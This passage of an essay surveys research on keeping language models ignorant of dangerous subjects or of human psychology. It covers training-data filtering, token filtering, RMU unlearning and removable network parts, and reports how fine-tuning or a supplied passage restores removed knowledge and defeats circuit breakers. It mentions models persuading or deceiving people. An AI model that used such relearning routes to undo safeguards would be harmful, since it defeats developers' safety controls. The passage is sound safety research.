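The results for the two Instruct models in the table support this interpretation. Both models got better at tasks about false beliefs about a container's contents after the change. But Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 41% to 17% on the control in which the person opens the container and so knows what is inside. The damaged model seems to have ignored the detail that changed the answer, which is a failure of reading comprehension more than of reasoning about minds.

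The drops are also somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried 25 sizes for the set of parameters and reported the one that lowered the score most. They did not test whether the altered models were less able to persuade or deceive anyone. A model might fail the question about James's keys and still produce a letter that frightens a pensioner into paying a fake bill, because its training data included many such letters. Knowledge of minds may still be separable from other knowledge, but the study gives little reason to think that separating them is easy.

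### Filtering the training data

A more direct approach is to remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Their filter used a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored some, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

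On the original four-option exam about dangerous biology, a program could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

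The filtered models also resisted learning the missing biology when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes forbidden text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

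The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. When the researchers included a relevant passage with each question, these models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closer parallel to removing psychology while keeping physiology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, using the words on both sides to tell, for example, whether "virus" referred to a disease or a computer program. The researchers then replaced the marked tokens with a blank marker.

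Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other sciences. An unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

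Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could still distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model. After training to refuse medical questions, models with the tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. If the same held for psychology, a model that knew little about minds might still recognise when a task was about them. The behaviorist genie and Garrabrant's idea of oversight both depend on something like this ability.

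### Unlearning and removable parts

Unlearning alters a model that has already learned the unwanted subject. RMU, a leading method, trains the model so that its internal activity on text about that subject moves toward a random pattern while its activity on other text stays the same. Much of the knowledge seems to remain in the model, however. Rathi and Radford needed only one-thirteenth as much text to restore a model's performance on medical text after RMU as they did after removing medical tokens from the training data.

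Another approach is to collect the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training and then delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved some of the network's units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these units, and the researchers switched the units off when the model trained on articles with other labels. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

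This method tolerates mistakes in the labels better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it normally. In Shilov and colleagues' approach, an unlabelled article can change the whole network, but it mainly changes the reserved units because they already process biology. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU.

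Newer methods try to add removable parts after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works on models divided into "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active for any token. It moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts that developers can remove. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) adds small gates that shut off selected neurons whenever a forbidden concept comes up. The original parameters don't change, so anyone with a copy of the model could presumably remove the gates and recover the knowledge.

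| Method | Best evidence of durability | Main difficulty with knowledge of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing biology | Most documents reveal something about people |
| Filtering tokens | Relearning medicine took 13 times as much text as after RMU | Actions reveal beliefs even without words such as "thinks" |
| Unlearning with RMU | Weak, since a little fine-tuning restores the subject | Ordinary text could restore it |
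| Removable parts | Relearning biology took seven times as much text as after RMU | Other skills may depend on the same parts |

### Why psychology is harder to remove than virology

Every success in the table concerns a subject with its own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

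Some knowledge of people consists of precise facts, and some is spread across many kinds of text. A filter could remove the papers reporting that anxious people overestimate rare dangers, but a model can also learn how fear affects people from news reports, product reviews and fairy tales. The story about James's keys doesn't contain the words "believe" or "think", yet it conveys that people act on what they last saw.

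Knowledge of minds is harder to filter out than knowledge of virology because far more documents contain it. Suppose, for illustration, that out of a billion documents, one million are about virology and 600 million reveal something about minds. A filter that removes 99% of the relevant documents would leave 10,000 about virology. For minds, it would leave six million, even after discarding more than half of the data. Models can learn from even a small remainder. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

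Knowledge of minds would also be easier to relearn than knowledge of dangerous biology. The dangerous-biology papers and exam belong to a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers would struggle to collect good material. Someone who wanted to teach a model about minds could use any library of novels. A chatbot would also receive new evidence about minds in every conversation. The filtered biology models could use information from a passage that someone supplied, and a user who writes "my sister is terrified of hospitals" supplies information about a mind.

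### Inferring what the data leave out

A model may also work out facts that no document in its training data states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five fine-tuning tasks that test this. In one, the researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. GPT-4 was better at such inferences than GPT-3.5.

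*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the related result that models absorb more from sources that earlier training data showed to be reliable. To do this, a model needs some record of which sources are reliable. That record could be the beginning of a model of other people, or only a score attached to each name.

Scientific and technical text is full of similar hints. Drug trials compare a medicine with a sugar pill and hide from patients which one they received. A model trained on reports of thousands of these trials could infer that patients' expectations affect how much pain they report. Instructions for childproof caps, safety rails and alarm systems reveal what people overlook and when they panic. A filter that removed these hints as well would remove much of the text on medicine and engineering.

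The experiments so far don't show that a model could rebuild psychology in this way. The models in *Connecting the Dots* had already learned the concept of a city and the location of Paris, while a filtered model might have no concept of belief with which to interpret the evidence. The models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently did not reconstruct the missing virology from the biology they were trained on. However, the general fact that people act on what they expect is easier to infer from scattered hints than a technical detail about one virus, because there is far more evidence for it.

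### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct attempt to train a capable general model on science while leaving out human psychology. In the closest result, researchers removed medical knowledge from models that kept most of their knowledge of biology. AlphaFold works without knowledge of psychology, but it is a narrow scientific program that can't read a paper or suggest an experiment.

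Researchers could run the experiment by blanking out every token that a classifier links to a mental state, while keeping anatomy, injury limits, traffic counts and disease rates. They would have to decide how to treat borderline material, such as pain scores and surveys of voters' beliefs. They would also need a comparison model trained on text with the same number of tokens blanked out at random, because gaps in the training text may make a model worse at everything.

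Researchers would then give the filtered model the false-belief task with all of its controls, along with questions on physiology and population statistics. Even if the model clearly failed on beliefs and passed the rest, that would not establish that it was safe to talk to. To test its safety, researchers could repeat the persuasion trials with both models and measure how far each one moves people's opinions. They could also measure how many ordinary conversations the filtered model needs before it matches the unfiltered one.
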